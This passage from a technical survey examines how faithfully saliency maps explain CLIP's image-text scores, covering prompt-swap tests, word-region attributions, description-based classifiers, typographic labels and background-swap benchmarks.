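Results need a separate interval for each model, because testing one model on 50,000 photographs still tests only that model. A claim about "CLIP models" requires tests on several image encoders of different sizes, and a claim about zero-shot classifiers requires tests on SigLIP as well. If the sign of the difference changes between models, an average across them would not describe any of the models accurately.

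### Two rankings of M2IB

Explanations of the same prediction often disagree. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, studied six methods and four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between such explanations. Published evaluations of the methods also conflict, and M2IB is the clearest case for CLIP. It came first on every image measure in the study by Wang and colleagues, but in the ImageNet study by Zhao and colleagues its insertion score minus its deletion score was −0.028, behind GAME at 0.025.

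| What differed | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-B/32, 49 patches | ViT-B/16, 196 patches |
| Images | 2,000 from the web, 500 chest X-rays | 50,000 from ImageNet, plus COCO |
| Training | Fine-tuned on radiology for the X-rays | No fine-tuning for ImageNet or COCO |
| Text | Captions and medical findings | Class names, and captions for COCO |
| Use of the map | Multiplies the image by the map's values, or removes the top quarter and retrains | Removes and restores pixels in the map's order |
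| Recorded result | Similarity, or loss after retraining | Accuracy, or success in retrieval |

M2IB's negative difference does not mean it performed below chance, so the conflict is only that it ranks behind GAME. The captions are unlikely to be the cause, because M2IB also ranked behind GAME on COCO's captions, at −0.033 against −0.017 for image retrieval.

The measure is a more likely explanation, because the confidence measures reward nearly the same thing that M2IB optimises. M2IB's settings may also matter. Wang and colleagues warn that different settings give different maps, and settings that suit 49 large patches may not suit 196 smaller ones.

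A third paper also reports scores that fit the lower ranking, but they probably come from the same run as Zhao and colleagues' scores and so add no independent evidence. *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists M2IB with an ImageNet deletion score of 0.3630 and an insertion score of 0.3351. Both match Zhao and colleagues' figures after rounding, as do the scores based on the five highest-ranked classes.

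The published results therefore do not establish whether M2IB or GAME is more faithful to CLIP. A small experiment could find the cause of the reversal by running both methods on both image encoders, with images from Conceptual Captions and ImageNet, and applying the confidence measures and the deletion and insertion tests, recording similarity throughout. That makes eight combinations, each with a random control and an interval based on images. If the order of the two methods changes only with the measure, they are good at different things, and any claim of faithfulness has to specify the measure. If the order changes with the encoder, the tester should retune M2IB for ViT-B/16 before blaming the method.

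## How prompts produce misleading maps and how to detect it

A saliency map can pass every test described so far and still mislead, because the user chooses the prompt and a viewer can easily mistake the map for an explanation of something else.

The prompt affects most maps in a simple way. The gradient of the similarity with respect to the image embedding is linear in $\hat t$, the prompt embedding scaled to length one. Grad-ECLIP combines this gradient with quantities that depend only on the image. Before it discards negative values, its map $M$ therefore satisfies

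$$M(a\,\hat t_1 + b\,\hat t_2) = a\,M(\hat t_1) + b\,M(\hat t_2)$$

With Grad-CAM, MaskCLIP and RISE, if a text's embedding lies partly in the direction of "duck", the text's similarity map contains part of the duck map, whether or not the text fits the picture.

### Naming a feature

A map for the prompt "a beak" highlights whatever raises the image's similarity to "a beak", which is often the beak. It doesn't follow that the beak decided the label, because CLIP chose the label with other prompts. Suppose that hiding the beak in a photograph of a crow has these effects:

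| Image | "a beak" | "a crow" | "a raven" | Crow minus raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Beak hidden | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A map that marks the beak is faithful to the image's similarity to the prompt "a beak", but the beak made no difference to the classifier's choice between crow and raven.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard for Finer-CAM. The user makes one map of the difference between two classes and another of a named attribute, such as "red epaulets". If the maps agree, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognises the key trait. If the maps differ a lot, the classifier may depend on something else, or the list of attributes may be incomplete. This is better than showing the attribute map alone, because one of the two maps concerns the classes. But agreement shows only that the same place matters to both scores.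 The class decision could depend on the shape or texture of a blackbird's shoulder rather than its colour.

A direct test is to mask the patches that the "beak" map highlights, measure how much the margin between the class prompts' scores falls, and compare that drop with the drops from masking equally large groups of patches elsewhere on the bird. If masking the highlighted patches doesn't cause a larger drop, the beak map is not evidence about why the model chose the label.

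### Attributes that are not in the picture

Zhao and colleagues made Grad-ECLIP maps of a photograph of several horses, none of them white. The map for "white" highlighted nothing, but the map for "white horse" highlighted the horses, much like the map for "horse". They found the same pattern with "feed skis" and "stand on sheep". Someone who saw only the map for "white horse" could reasonably conclude that CLIP had detected a white horse.

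Zhao and colleagues then examined 60 COCO images, 30 with adjective-noun phrases and 30 with verb-noun phrases. The sum of the two words' maps closely matched the map of the phrase, with average cosine similarities of 0.975 and 0.981 for phrases that fitted the image, and 0.948 and 0.976 for phrases that did not. They infer that CLIP separates a phrase into words and attends to each of them.

Because the formula is linear, if the embedding of "white horse" is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings of "white" and "horse", Grad-ECLIP's maps have to add up in the same way, apart from the discarded negative values. This suggests a more modest reading of the result, as mainly a finding about the text encoder. A tester can check without any image how well a weighted sum of the two word embeddings reproduces the phrase embedding.

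Cosine similarity also makes maps without negative values look alike, so correlation is a safer measure for comparing them. Two unrelated maps whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, maps for colour words had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 to the outlines of the right objects, but a correlation of only 0.04.

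The similarity score does not reliably expose the false attribute either. It was usually lower for phrases that did not fit the image than for the noun alone, but only slightly. Such small differences can still decide a label, so it is more useful to compare the phrase with one that has the true attribute. If the horses are brown, the tester should record the margin of "brown horse" over "white horse" and map that margin. The contribution of "horse" then mostly cancels, and the map shows what CLIP uses to tell the colours apart. If the margin is near zero, CLIP barely favours either colour, so the map has no colour decision to explain.

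### Rescaled colours

Most software stretches each map to the full colour range before displaying it:

$$H'_i = \frac{H_i - \min_j H_j}{\max_j H_j - \min_j H_j}$$

Rescaling gives the hottest patch in each map the value 1, so a map of a negligible effect looks as intense as a map of a strong one. Suppose a photograph contains no tractor, and the raw values run from 0 to 0.010 for "duck" and from 0 to 0.0005 for "tractor". After rescaling, both maps have a bright red region, although the highest raw value for "tractor" is 20 times smaller.

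Thresholds can sharpen this false signal. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, present TCLIP, which makes a separate map for each word of a prompt. For each word, it fits two bell curves to the patch values, sets every value below their crossing point to the minimum, and smooths the result. This produces a focused map even for words with no visible counterpart, such as "with", "joyful" and "vibrant". For "a woman with her dog and cat", the map for "with" highlights an area between the woman and her pets. Khan and Lee treat such maps as showing how CLIP represents abstract ideas, but this interpretation requires evidence that the word affects the score. A simple first check is to delete "with" and measure whether the similarity changes.

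To avoid the problem, the tester should display all maps of an image on one colour scale and print the similarity next to each. Nonsense prompts can provide a baseline for the similarity, which is needed because CLIP gives even unrelated text a value well above zero. Masking the hottest 10% of patches and reporting how much the similarity falls also helps. A caption such as "similarity 0.18, falls by 0.001 when the hottest patches are masked" makes a bright map for "tractor" much less convincing.

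### Maps that hardly respond to the prompt

Rollout and raw attention ignore the prompt altogether, and some other methods respond to it only weakly. In Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, a CLIP map combines two parts. One part, $\Psi^{cls}$, follows what each patch contributes to the class token. The other, $\Psi^{comp}$, is high for patches whose final outputs match the text poorly, since background patches tend to match it best. The combined map is

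$$\Psi = \Psi^{cls} + \Psi^{comp} - \Psi^{cls}\,\Psi^{comp}$$

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that $\Psi^{comp}$ marks all potentially relevant patches and is not specific to the query. In the combined formula, it also weakens the effect of $\Psi^{cls}$, which is specific. If $\Psi^{comp}$ is 0.8 for a patch and a new prompt raises $\Psi^{cls}$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the combined value rises only from 0.82 to 0.90. This may suit the method's purpose of highlighting useful parts of an image before another model processes it, but it makes the map a poor explanation of one prompt's score.

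A saliency map that hardly changes when the prompt changes can still be correct. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) notes that CLIP's text embeddings share a large common component. By the linear formula, this component adds the same pattern to every similarity map. Mapping the margin, the difference between two prompts' similarity scores, removes that pattern.

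Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a position word, as in "left sphere", did not change how well the map agreed with the object on the left. They conclude that position words do not influence CLIP's matching. This may be true, but the same result would appear if CLIP used the word and Grad-ECLIP failed to show this. Comparing the scores for "left sphere" and "right sphere" on an image and its mirror image would help distinguish the two explanations.

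### Synonyms and templates

Rewording a prompt can change which regions a saliency map highlights while CLIP still predicts the same label. Even close synonyms have different embeddings, so the evidence behind the similarity between image and prompt can change.

The clearest measurements of sensitivity to wording come from a related task. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026) used an object detector to find people in 263 COCO images. They cropped each detected person, embedded every crop with CLIP, and selected the crop most similar to a prompt. The prompts "a person" and "a human" selected different crops in 17% of the images. Across six prompts, CLIP selected an average of 2.11 different crops per image, and it selected more than one crop in over 55% of the images.

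This experiment measures which region CLIP selects rather than saliency, because CLIP processed each crop as a separate image and no one computed a heat map. Selecting only the highest-scoring crop also exaggerates small differences. If two people score 0.251 and 0.250, a tiny change in the prompt can switch the selection, while a heat map would barely change. The average of 2.11 is hard to interpret because the prompts included "a woman" and "a boy with a hat", which ought to select different people. The 17% figure is more useful, although some images had only one candidate and could not produce a disagreement.

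Deka and colleagues also compared the text embeddings. "A person" and "a human" have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but two unit vectors that similar still differ by a vector of length 0.35. Across the 15 pairs of prompts, text similarity explained only 34% of the variation in disagreement, so a tester can't assume that two prompts with close embeddings will give the same map.

Averaging prompts does not show which map is right. *MADPromptS* (2025) used CLIP to detect face photographs that blend two people, and found that heat maps for combined sets of prompts mixed the characteristics of the maps for each set. The linear formula predicts this, and such a map can hide disagreement between the prompts. Deka and colleagues argue that averaging also shifts the selection towards generic regions or background. They support this with example images rather than a comparison against annotated people.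 The detector had also labelled every candidate region as a person, so the claim needs a proper test.

The tester should make a saliency map for each of several paraphrases of the prompt and check how well each map predicts the effect of masking on every paraphrase's score. If the map for "a human" predicts the effect on the "person" score as well as the map for "a person" does, the difference between the maps has no practical meaning. If each map best predicts the effect on its own prompt's score, the wording has changed what the image-text similarity depends on, and both maps may be faithful.

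### The prompt-swap test

All these problems call for the same kind of check. The tester changes the prompt, keeps the image, and records the change in the map and in the score together. A map should change when the computation behind the score changes, and not otherwise. Five swaps cover most cases:

| Swap | Example for a duck photograph | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rival class | "a photo of a goose" | Heat that supports both classes |
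| Absent object | "a photo of a tractor" | Convincing maps of things that are not there |
| Nonsense word | "a photo of a jmhj" | Heat that comes from the template or the method |
| Paraphrase | "a picture of a duck" | Sensitivity to wording |
| Negation | "a photo with no duck" | Words that CLIP or the map disregards |

The score alone is not enough, because two prompts can have the same similarity for different reasons. The tester also needs to know how the score responds when parts of the image are missing. The random masks described earlier make this cheap, because the same masked images serve for every prompt and each new prompt needs only one run of the text encoder. For prompts $a$ and $b$ and masks $m$, the two quantities to compare are

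$$r_{model} = \text{corr}_m\big(s_a(m),\, s_b(m)\big), \qquad r_{map} = \text{corr}_m\big(h_a(m),\, h_b(m)\big)$$

where $s_a(m)$ is the similarity of the masked image to prompt $a$, and $h_a(m)$ is the total heat of the visible patches in the map for $a$. Every mask should leave the same number of patches visible. Otherwise, both correlations will be high simply because similarity and total heat tend to fall as more of the image disappears.

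If $r_{model}$ is high and $r_{map}$ is low, the map has changed without a matching change in the model, and the method is probably adding noise. If $r_{model}$ is low and $r_{map}$ is high, the map does not show a real change in the model, perhaps because it contains a fixed pattern. If both are high or both are low, the map passes this check but could still mark the wrong regions for both prompts, so the tester should also compute the correlation between $h_a(m)$ and $s_a(m)$.

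A saliency map for a negated prompt should reflect how CLIP scores the image, even if that conflicts with the prompt's meaning. If "a photo with no duck" scores almost as high as "a photo of a duck", and the masks change both scores in the same way, then the "no" has little effect on CLIP's output, and a faithful map should still highlight the duck. A blank map would look more sensible but would be unfaithful to the model.

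*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) recorded both changes after replacing one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. It measured the similarity between caption and image, and the value that its attribution method assigned to the link between the object word and the object's region. On a small hand-made set from COCO, the similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the value of the link. On a larger set of automatically generated captions, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%, so in at least 15% of that set the similarity fell but the link did not weaken. Reporting both changes for each case would show exactly how often they disagree.

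The tester should choose several prompts for each swap in advance. One nonsense word may happen to resemble a real one, and results from a single paraphrase may not hold for other wordings.

### Which word matched which region

A heat map for a prompt with several words has one number per region. It can't show which word matched which region, because it has already added up the effects of all the words. Suppose the prompt is "a cat and a dog", and compare a model that matches the words correctly with one that matches them the wrong way round:

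| Region | Correct: "cat" | Correct: "dog" | Crossed: "cat" | Crossed: "dog" | Heat in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The two models have identical heat maps, and in each model the two words are equally important, so adding a map of word importance, as Grad-ECLIP does, doesn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues leave the matching of words to regions for future work. TCLIP gives every word its own map, but it does this by comparing the final outputs of patches and words, which CLIP's score doesn't use.

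A second-order map scores pairs instead. Moeller and colleagues, whose method later work calls XCLIP, start from the similarity $f(a,b)$ of image $a$ and text $b$. They choose a reference for each input that should contain no information, a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$, and consider

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

This removes whatever the image contributes without the text and whatever the text contributes without the image. Because the two encoders are separate, the remainder splits exactly into a sum over pairs of an image feature $i$ and a text feature $j$, apart from a numerical error:

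$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\right) (b - r_b)_j$$

Here $J^a_{ki}$ measures how strongly channel $k$ of the image embedding responds to feature $i$, averaged over 50 steps on a straight line from the reference to the real image. $J^b_{kj}$ is the equivalent for the text. Summing $A_{ij}$ over the features of each patch and each word gives one value per patch-word pair. Adding the values for one word gives its heat map.

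The pair values add up to the similarity only if the three reference terms are close to zero. That condition fails if a black image has a similarity of 0.20 to the caption, so a tester should compute and report these terms. Moeller and colleagues also take features from a late layer, where each position already contains content from elsewhere in the input. They say the maps are not guaranteed to be faithful.

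FIxLIP, from *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, uses random masks instead of gradients. It predicts the similarity with

$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{\{i,j\}}$$

where $M$ is again the set of visible tokens. Unlike XCLIP, it includes values for single patches and words, and for pairs within the image or within the text. An ordinary saliency map follows from it by giving each patch the value $e_i + p\sum_{j} e_{\{i,j\}}$, with $p$ as in the random-mask test. That sum is the step at which the information about pairs disappears.

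The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 25,425 with 196 patches and 30 words or word pieces, so for larger models FIxLIP fits only a selection of them. It reduces computation by masking images and texts separately and then scoring every combination, so each encoder processes its own masked inputs only once.

Word-patch pairs can reveal errors that aren't visible in a heat map. In one example, the strongest pair linked the word "doll" to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". *From What to How* lists writing in images, ambiguous prompts and compound nouns among CLIP's persistent failures, so such cases deserve a specific check. Pairs can also have negative values. When Moeller and colleagues examined COCO images with two different objects, the link between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the link between a word and the other object was negative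 in 65.6%. Methods that discard negative values can't show that a mismatch lowers CLIP's score for the caption.

### The four-image test

The FIxLIP paper tests whether an explanation can keep several objects apart. The test combines four ImageNet photographs into one picture, such as a goldfish, a husky, a pizza and a tractor, and names one to four of the objects in the text. Each class name should have positive links to its own photograph and negative links to the others. The score is the share of the total absolute value that meets this expectation, averaged over 500 inputs. The paper gives 0.25 as the chance level. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the results were:

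| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values of single tokens | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Grad-ECLIP falls almost to chance with four objects. All versions of FIxLIP stay above 0.75 throughout, and XCLIP does too when the text names at least two objects.

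The scores fall largely because one map has to serve for all $K$ words. If the map has no negative values, at most $1/K$ of its heat can be in the right place for each word on average. A map that covered all the named objects perfectly would therefore score about 1, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25 for one, two, three and four objects. Grad-ECLIP's scores for two or more objects are close to these limits, and the small differences probably come from how the test combines the map with word importance. The result confirms that a single map can't pair words with regions, but it doesn't show that Grad-ECLIP is wrong about which regions matter to the whole prompt.

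The test also assumes that CLIP matched every word to the right photograph. If CLIP matched "husky" to the snow in another picture, a faithful explanation would lose points for highlighting that snow. A high score therefore shows that a method can separate objects, but it is weaker evidence that the method describes what CLIP did.

XCLIP has the best scores with two or more objects but does poorly in the same paper's insertion and deletion tests. The researchers attribute the poor results to its lack of values for single tokens and for pairs within one input. XCLIP did well in Moeller and colleagues' own tests. With the original CLIP on COCO, deleting patches in XCLIP's order gave an area under the similarity curve of 16.33, and inserting them in that order gave 24.43. A random order gave 20.47 in both tests.

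Moeller and colleagues remove either image patches or caption words and leave the other input intact. The FIxLIP paper ranks patches and words together and removes both, so an explanation must also predict how losing one word changes the role of another. Removing only patches is closer to how a zero-shot classifier with fixed prompts is used, so XCLIP's poor result on the joint test is not a strong reason to reject it for that purpose.

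### Class descriptions offered as reasons

Words can also serve as explanations without any heat map. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, had the language model GPT-3 list visual features for each class, such as a hen's beak and feathers. CLIP then compares the image with each description $d$ in the list $D(c)$, and the class score is the average:

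$$s(c,x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d,x)$$

where $\phi(d,x)$ is CLIP's similarity between the image and the description. The user can read which descriptions scored highest, and Menon and Vondrick call the method "explainable by construction".

The similarities between the image and each description add up exactly to the class score. But every prompt includes the class name, as in "hen, which has a beak", because a "long tail" means something different for a mouse than for an elephant. A high similarity may therefore reflect the word "hen" and not the beak. In a related failure, when Menon and Vondrick searched for images matching "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", two of the top ten were Chow Chow dogs.

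*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests a control called WaffleCLIP, which replaces the descriptions with random words or characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj". The table shows accuracy with ViT-B/32, averaged over eight datasets.

| Prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34% |
| GPT-3 descriptions | 58.56% |
| One shared random set of GPT-3 descriptions for all classes | 58.16% |
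| Random words and characters | 58.57% |

Here, random text worked as well as the descriptions, and with two other image encoders it worked only slightly worse. Using the best-matching description instead of the average lowered accuracy, although this should have helped if CLIP were recognising particular features. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging many prompts. *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) likewise argues that averaging reduces noise in the embedding of the class name.

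The gain that Menon and Vondrick got from adding descriptions also depended on the baseline. They reported that ImageNet accuracy rose from 58.46% to 62.97% for this encoder. When Roth and colleagues started every prompt with "A photo of a", class names alone reached 62.01%, and descriptions added only 1.1 points.

CLIP may still use descriptions even if they give the same average accuracy as random text. Roth and colleagues found that the descriptions affected classification differently from random text and that the two could complement each other. When they added GPT-3 descriptions to random text and a broad category name, average accuracy rose from 59.47% to 60.21%. They attribute this partly to a different kind of structured noise, not only to meaning. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025), which builds on the same method, reports problems with how CLIP processes fine-grained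 descriptions.

Menon and Vondrick report one result that random words could hardly reproduce. They added a few images of the game Wordle and the ship Ever Given, which became widely known after CLIP's training, to the set being searched. Searching by description returned all of them in the top ten results, while searching by name returned none of the Wordle images and 10% of the ship images. CLIP can therefore use a description when it has learned little about the name. For a familiar class such as "hen", the score may still depend mostly on the name.

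They also edited the descriptions for "wedding" to include clothing from more cultures, which made CLIP more accurate on photographs of such weddings. This shows that the descriptions affect the label, as they should if they are reasons for it. But the edited classifier chose "wedding" if any of several sets of descriptions scored highest, which gave that class extra chances to be chosen. A control with the same number of random sets would show how much of the improvement came from the meaning of the edits.

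To test whether a description is a reason for a label, the tester can take its score and subtract the average score of random descriptions with the same class name. If "tiger, which has stripes" scores 0.290 and the random versions average 0.286, the stripes account for at most 0.004, even if the description has a long bar in the chart. The tester should do the same for the rival class, since the word "stripes" may raise both scores, and then mask the striped areas to check that the advantage from "stripes" disappears.

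Words fitted to a prompt afterwards call for even more caution. Kamiya and colleagues studied prompt learning, which uses labelled images to replace a prompt's wording with optimised numbers, so the result is no longer a zero-shot classifier. They expressed each prompt embedding as a mixture of words from a 10,000-word dictionary. Across 11 datasets, on average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-ranked words stayed in the top ten after learning. For the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten and "defend" and "baseman" entered it, while accuracy on that dataset improved by 60.3 points.

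Kamiya and colleagues warn that the weights are fitted values, not measurements of concepts inside CLIP, and that related words can replace one another in the mixture. The weights therefore do not establish that the improved classifier looks for baseball players. Reproducing a learned prompt closely took about 450 words, so a list of ten omits most of the mixture. The researchers did not test whether removing a word's contribution changes any label.

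## Causal tests with edited images and disabled model components

A deletion test removes the parts of an image that a saliency map ranks highest, so the map determines the edits. A causal test starts with a named feature instead, such as the water behind a bird. The tester computes the map, records what it implies about that feature's effect on the classifier's decision, then changes the feature and measures the actual effect.

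### Object and background, each present or neutral

Suppose CLIP labels a photograph "water ouzel", and the second-highest-scoring label is "robin". The tester makes three edited versions: the bird on a plain backdrop, the stream without the bird, and the plain backdrop alone. The table shows the margin of "water ouzel" over "robin", multiplied by CLIP's scale of 100.

| | Stream present | Background neutral |
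|---|---|---|
| Bird present | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| No bird | 2.5 | 0 |

The stream adds 2.5 to the margin with or without the bird, and the bird adds 1.5 with or without the stream. The stream has the larger effect, so a map that puts 95% of its heat on the bird is misleading. With the bird alone, the bird's label would still beat "robin", with a probability of 81.8%, so CLIP can recognise this bird without the stream.

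In general, let $m_{11}$ be the margin with both features, $m_{10}$ with the object only, $m_{01}$ with the background only and $m_{00}$ with neither. The average effects and the interaction $I$ are

$$E_{obj} = \frac{(m_{11}-m_{01}) + (m_{10}-m_{00})}{2}, \qquad E_{bg} = \frac{(m_{11}-m_{10}) + (m_{01}-m_{00})}{2}$$

$$I = m_{11}-m_{10}-m_{01}+m_{00}$$

The two effects always add up to $m_{11}-m_{00}$, and they are the Shapley values of the two features. The interaction is zero here because neither feature changes the other's effect on the margin. It would not be zero if we measured probabilities, because the bird adds 5.8 percentage points with the stream and 31.8 without it. Measures based on probabilities, such as the relative drop that Zhang and colleagues use to test Finer-CAM, can therefore show an interaction when the margins have none.

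A region's share of the heat equals its share of the effect only if the mapping method is additive. A method is additive if its values, including the negative ones, add up to the difference between the real image's score and the neutral image's score. An additive map of this margin, with the same neutral image, would give the bird 37.5% of the total and the background 62.5%. Grad-CAM, Grad-ECLIP and most other methods for CLIP are not additive, so 95% of the heat on the bird does not strictly mean 95% of the margin, though many readers will take it that way. The tester can still check across many photographs whether the background's share of the heat rises with its share of the effect.

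The comparison should use the total heat in each region, because colours can mislead even when the map is additive. If the bird covers 40 patches and the background 156, an accurate map gives each bird patch 0.0375 and each background patch about 0.016. The background accounts for most of the margin, but if its importance is spread evenly, the usual rescaling to the full colour range would set its patches to 0 and make them disappear.

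The neutral versions also need checking. If the plain backdrop alone has a margin of 1.2 instead of 0, the prompts or the backdrop already favour one class. Repeating the test with several backdrops shows how much the effects depend on the backdrop used.

### Words pasted on objects

Written words are useful for testing saliency maps because the tester knows exactly where they are in the image. If an object has a written label on it, CLIP may give the word on the label as the class. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that Goh and colleagues first described this effect in 2021.

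Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured this with 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They made a second version of each by painting over the writing in the colour of the note, and a third by adding the word back in a digital font. The note is present in all three, so its paper and position cannot explain a change in the label. The model chose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

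| Model | Writing removed | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on text-filtered CommonPool | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 at 384 pixels | 99.7% | 87.3% | 81.7% |

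OpenAI's models usually predicted the handwritten word instead of the object. Across 99 models, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and digital text by 36. These averages probably understate the problem for useful models because they include some models trained on little data. Those models scored only about 74% without any writing and lost no accuracy when it was added, perhaps because they cannot read.

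Training data makes a large difference, as seen in the three ViT-B/16 versions of CLIP in the table. SigLIP's lead may also come partly from its data, since it averaged 75.8% against 69.0% for CLIP when both were trained on the same data. Westerhoff and colleagues report that models with smaller patches are more easily misled. The cleanest comparison, between two base-size models trained on LAION-2B, supports this only modestly (74.7% with 32-pixel patches and 69.2% with 16-pixel patches). Most of the models with 14-pixel patches are also much larger, and the largest of them scored 70.9%, which does not fit the pattern.

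The study tests labels, but its paired images are also well suited to testing saliency maps. For each pair, the tester measures how much the writing changes the margin of "taxi" over "clock", then makes a saliency map for that margin. The map should show high heat on the note for pairs in which the writing had a large effect, and low heat if the effect was small. A map of the similarity to "clock" would be unsuitable for this test because it might not show what supported "taxi".

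A large note can collect a lot of heat simply because of its size. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, correct for area when they measure how strongly parts of the image encoder respond to text. Their ratio can be adapted to saliency maps:

$$T = \frac{\bar h_{text}}{\bar h_{text} + \bar h_{rest}}$$

where $\bar h_{text}$ is the average heat of the patches with writing and $\bar h_{rest}$ is the average of the others. A value of 0.5 means that the writing gets no more heat per patch than the rest of the picture. The tester should also try scrambled letters. If they hardly change the margin but get as much heat as "taxi", the map is responding to dark strokes on bright paper.

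### Background swaps

The Waterbirds dataset places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, giving four groups of bird and background. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, found that a ViT-L version of CLIP classified only 47.7% of images correctly in its worst group. Because every background is either water or land, the dataset allows a comparison between the two but cannot measure the effect of either against a neutral background.

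COVAR, a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, covers more kinds of scene. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points on COVAR's edited images, as mentioned earlier. The researchers started with 50 photographs from each of the 33 classes and used the image editor Emu2 to place each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room or a railway track, which produced 33,000 images. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels. The drop for water ouzels fits the earlier map that highlighted the water, although it was measured across the class, not on that photograph alone.

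Some wrong labels clearly matched the new setting. Railway tracks often led CLIP to predict a locomotive or a bullet train, whatever the object was, and it labelled a barn spider on a beach "crab". A tester can use such cases to check a saliency map of the difference between the wrong label's score and the right label's score. If changing the beach back to a forest removes the label "crab", the map should have highlighted the beach.

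### Which errors come from the background?

A drop in accuracy alone does not show that the background caused the errors. CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark of 45 animal classes, divides its photographs into an easy set and a hard set and treats the difference in accuracy as an effect of the background. Agarwal and colleagues object that the sets also differ in pose and viewpoint, and that the difference in pose may explain the errors for flamingos, for example. They also note that the division was based on CLIP's accuracy, so part of the gap results from how the photographs were sorted.

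They therefore sorted the errors by cause. For each misclassified image, they computed a CCI map of the predicted class, which shows how much the similarity falls when the model cannot attend to a given cluster of patches. A segmentation program, GroundedSAM, outlined the foreground. If the map overlapped more with the background than with the foreground, they counted the error as background-driven. For the other errors, the language model GPT-4o judged whether the predicted and true class names referred to things that look alike.

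| Images | Share of errors that are background-driven | Share that confuse similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.1% | 46.6% |
| CounterAnimals | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 15.6% | 43.7% |

In CounterAnimals, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background drove a similar share of the errors in both sets (6.23% and 7.26%), or about 2.0% of all easy images and 3.4% of all hard ones. By this count, the background explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates.

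These results can't support a claim that CCI is faithful, because the errors were diagnosed using CCI. If its maps favour objects, it will attribute few errors to the background, however often CLIP relies on it. The outlines also lower this count, because GroundedSAM was prompted with both the named class and "foreground objects". A bucket that misled CLIP therefore counts as foreground, even though it is not the animal in question.

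When Agarwal and colleagues made the objects smaller, the background-driven share for ViT-B/16 rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. CLIP may rely more on the background when the object is small, but a random map would also put more of its heat there, because the background fills more of the image. Running the same sorting procedure with random maps of the same coarseness would show how much of the rise is due to area.

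Editing the images again would avoid this circularity. The tester could group misclassified images by whether CCI attributes the error to the background or the foreground, replace every background with a neutral one, and count how often the wrong label disappears in each group. If it disappears in 60% of the background group and 15% of the foreground group, CCI's diagnosis has predictive value, but if the rates are about equal, it has none. The same experiment could compare CCI with Grad-ECLIP or any other method.

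### What image editors leave behind

Image editors can change more than the feature under test. Agarwal and colleagues instructed Emu2 to edit only the background and leave the subject intact, but the editor may still have smoothed feathers, altered the light on the animal or drawn a strange edge around it. The classes that lost the most accuracy may include animals whose fine details were lost in the edit. Such damage could also explain why other CLIP versions did poorly on mostly the same classes, because a damaged image is harder for all of them to classify.

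The best control is an edit that changes everything except the feature of interest, such as replacing one stream with another. Suppose CLIP's accuracy is 70% on the original photographs, 60% with a new background of the same kind and 46% with a background of a different kind. Of the 24 points lost, 10 come from the editing and 14 from the change in the kind of background. Without this control, a researcher would attribute all 24 points to the kind of background.

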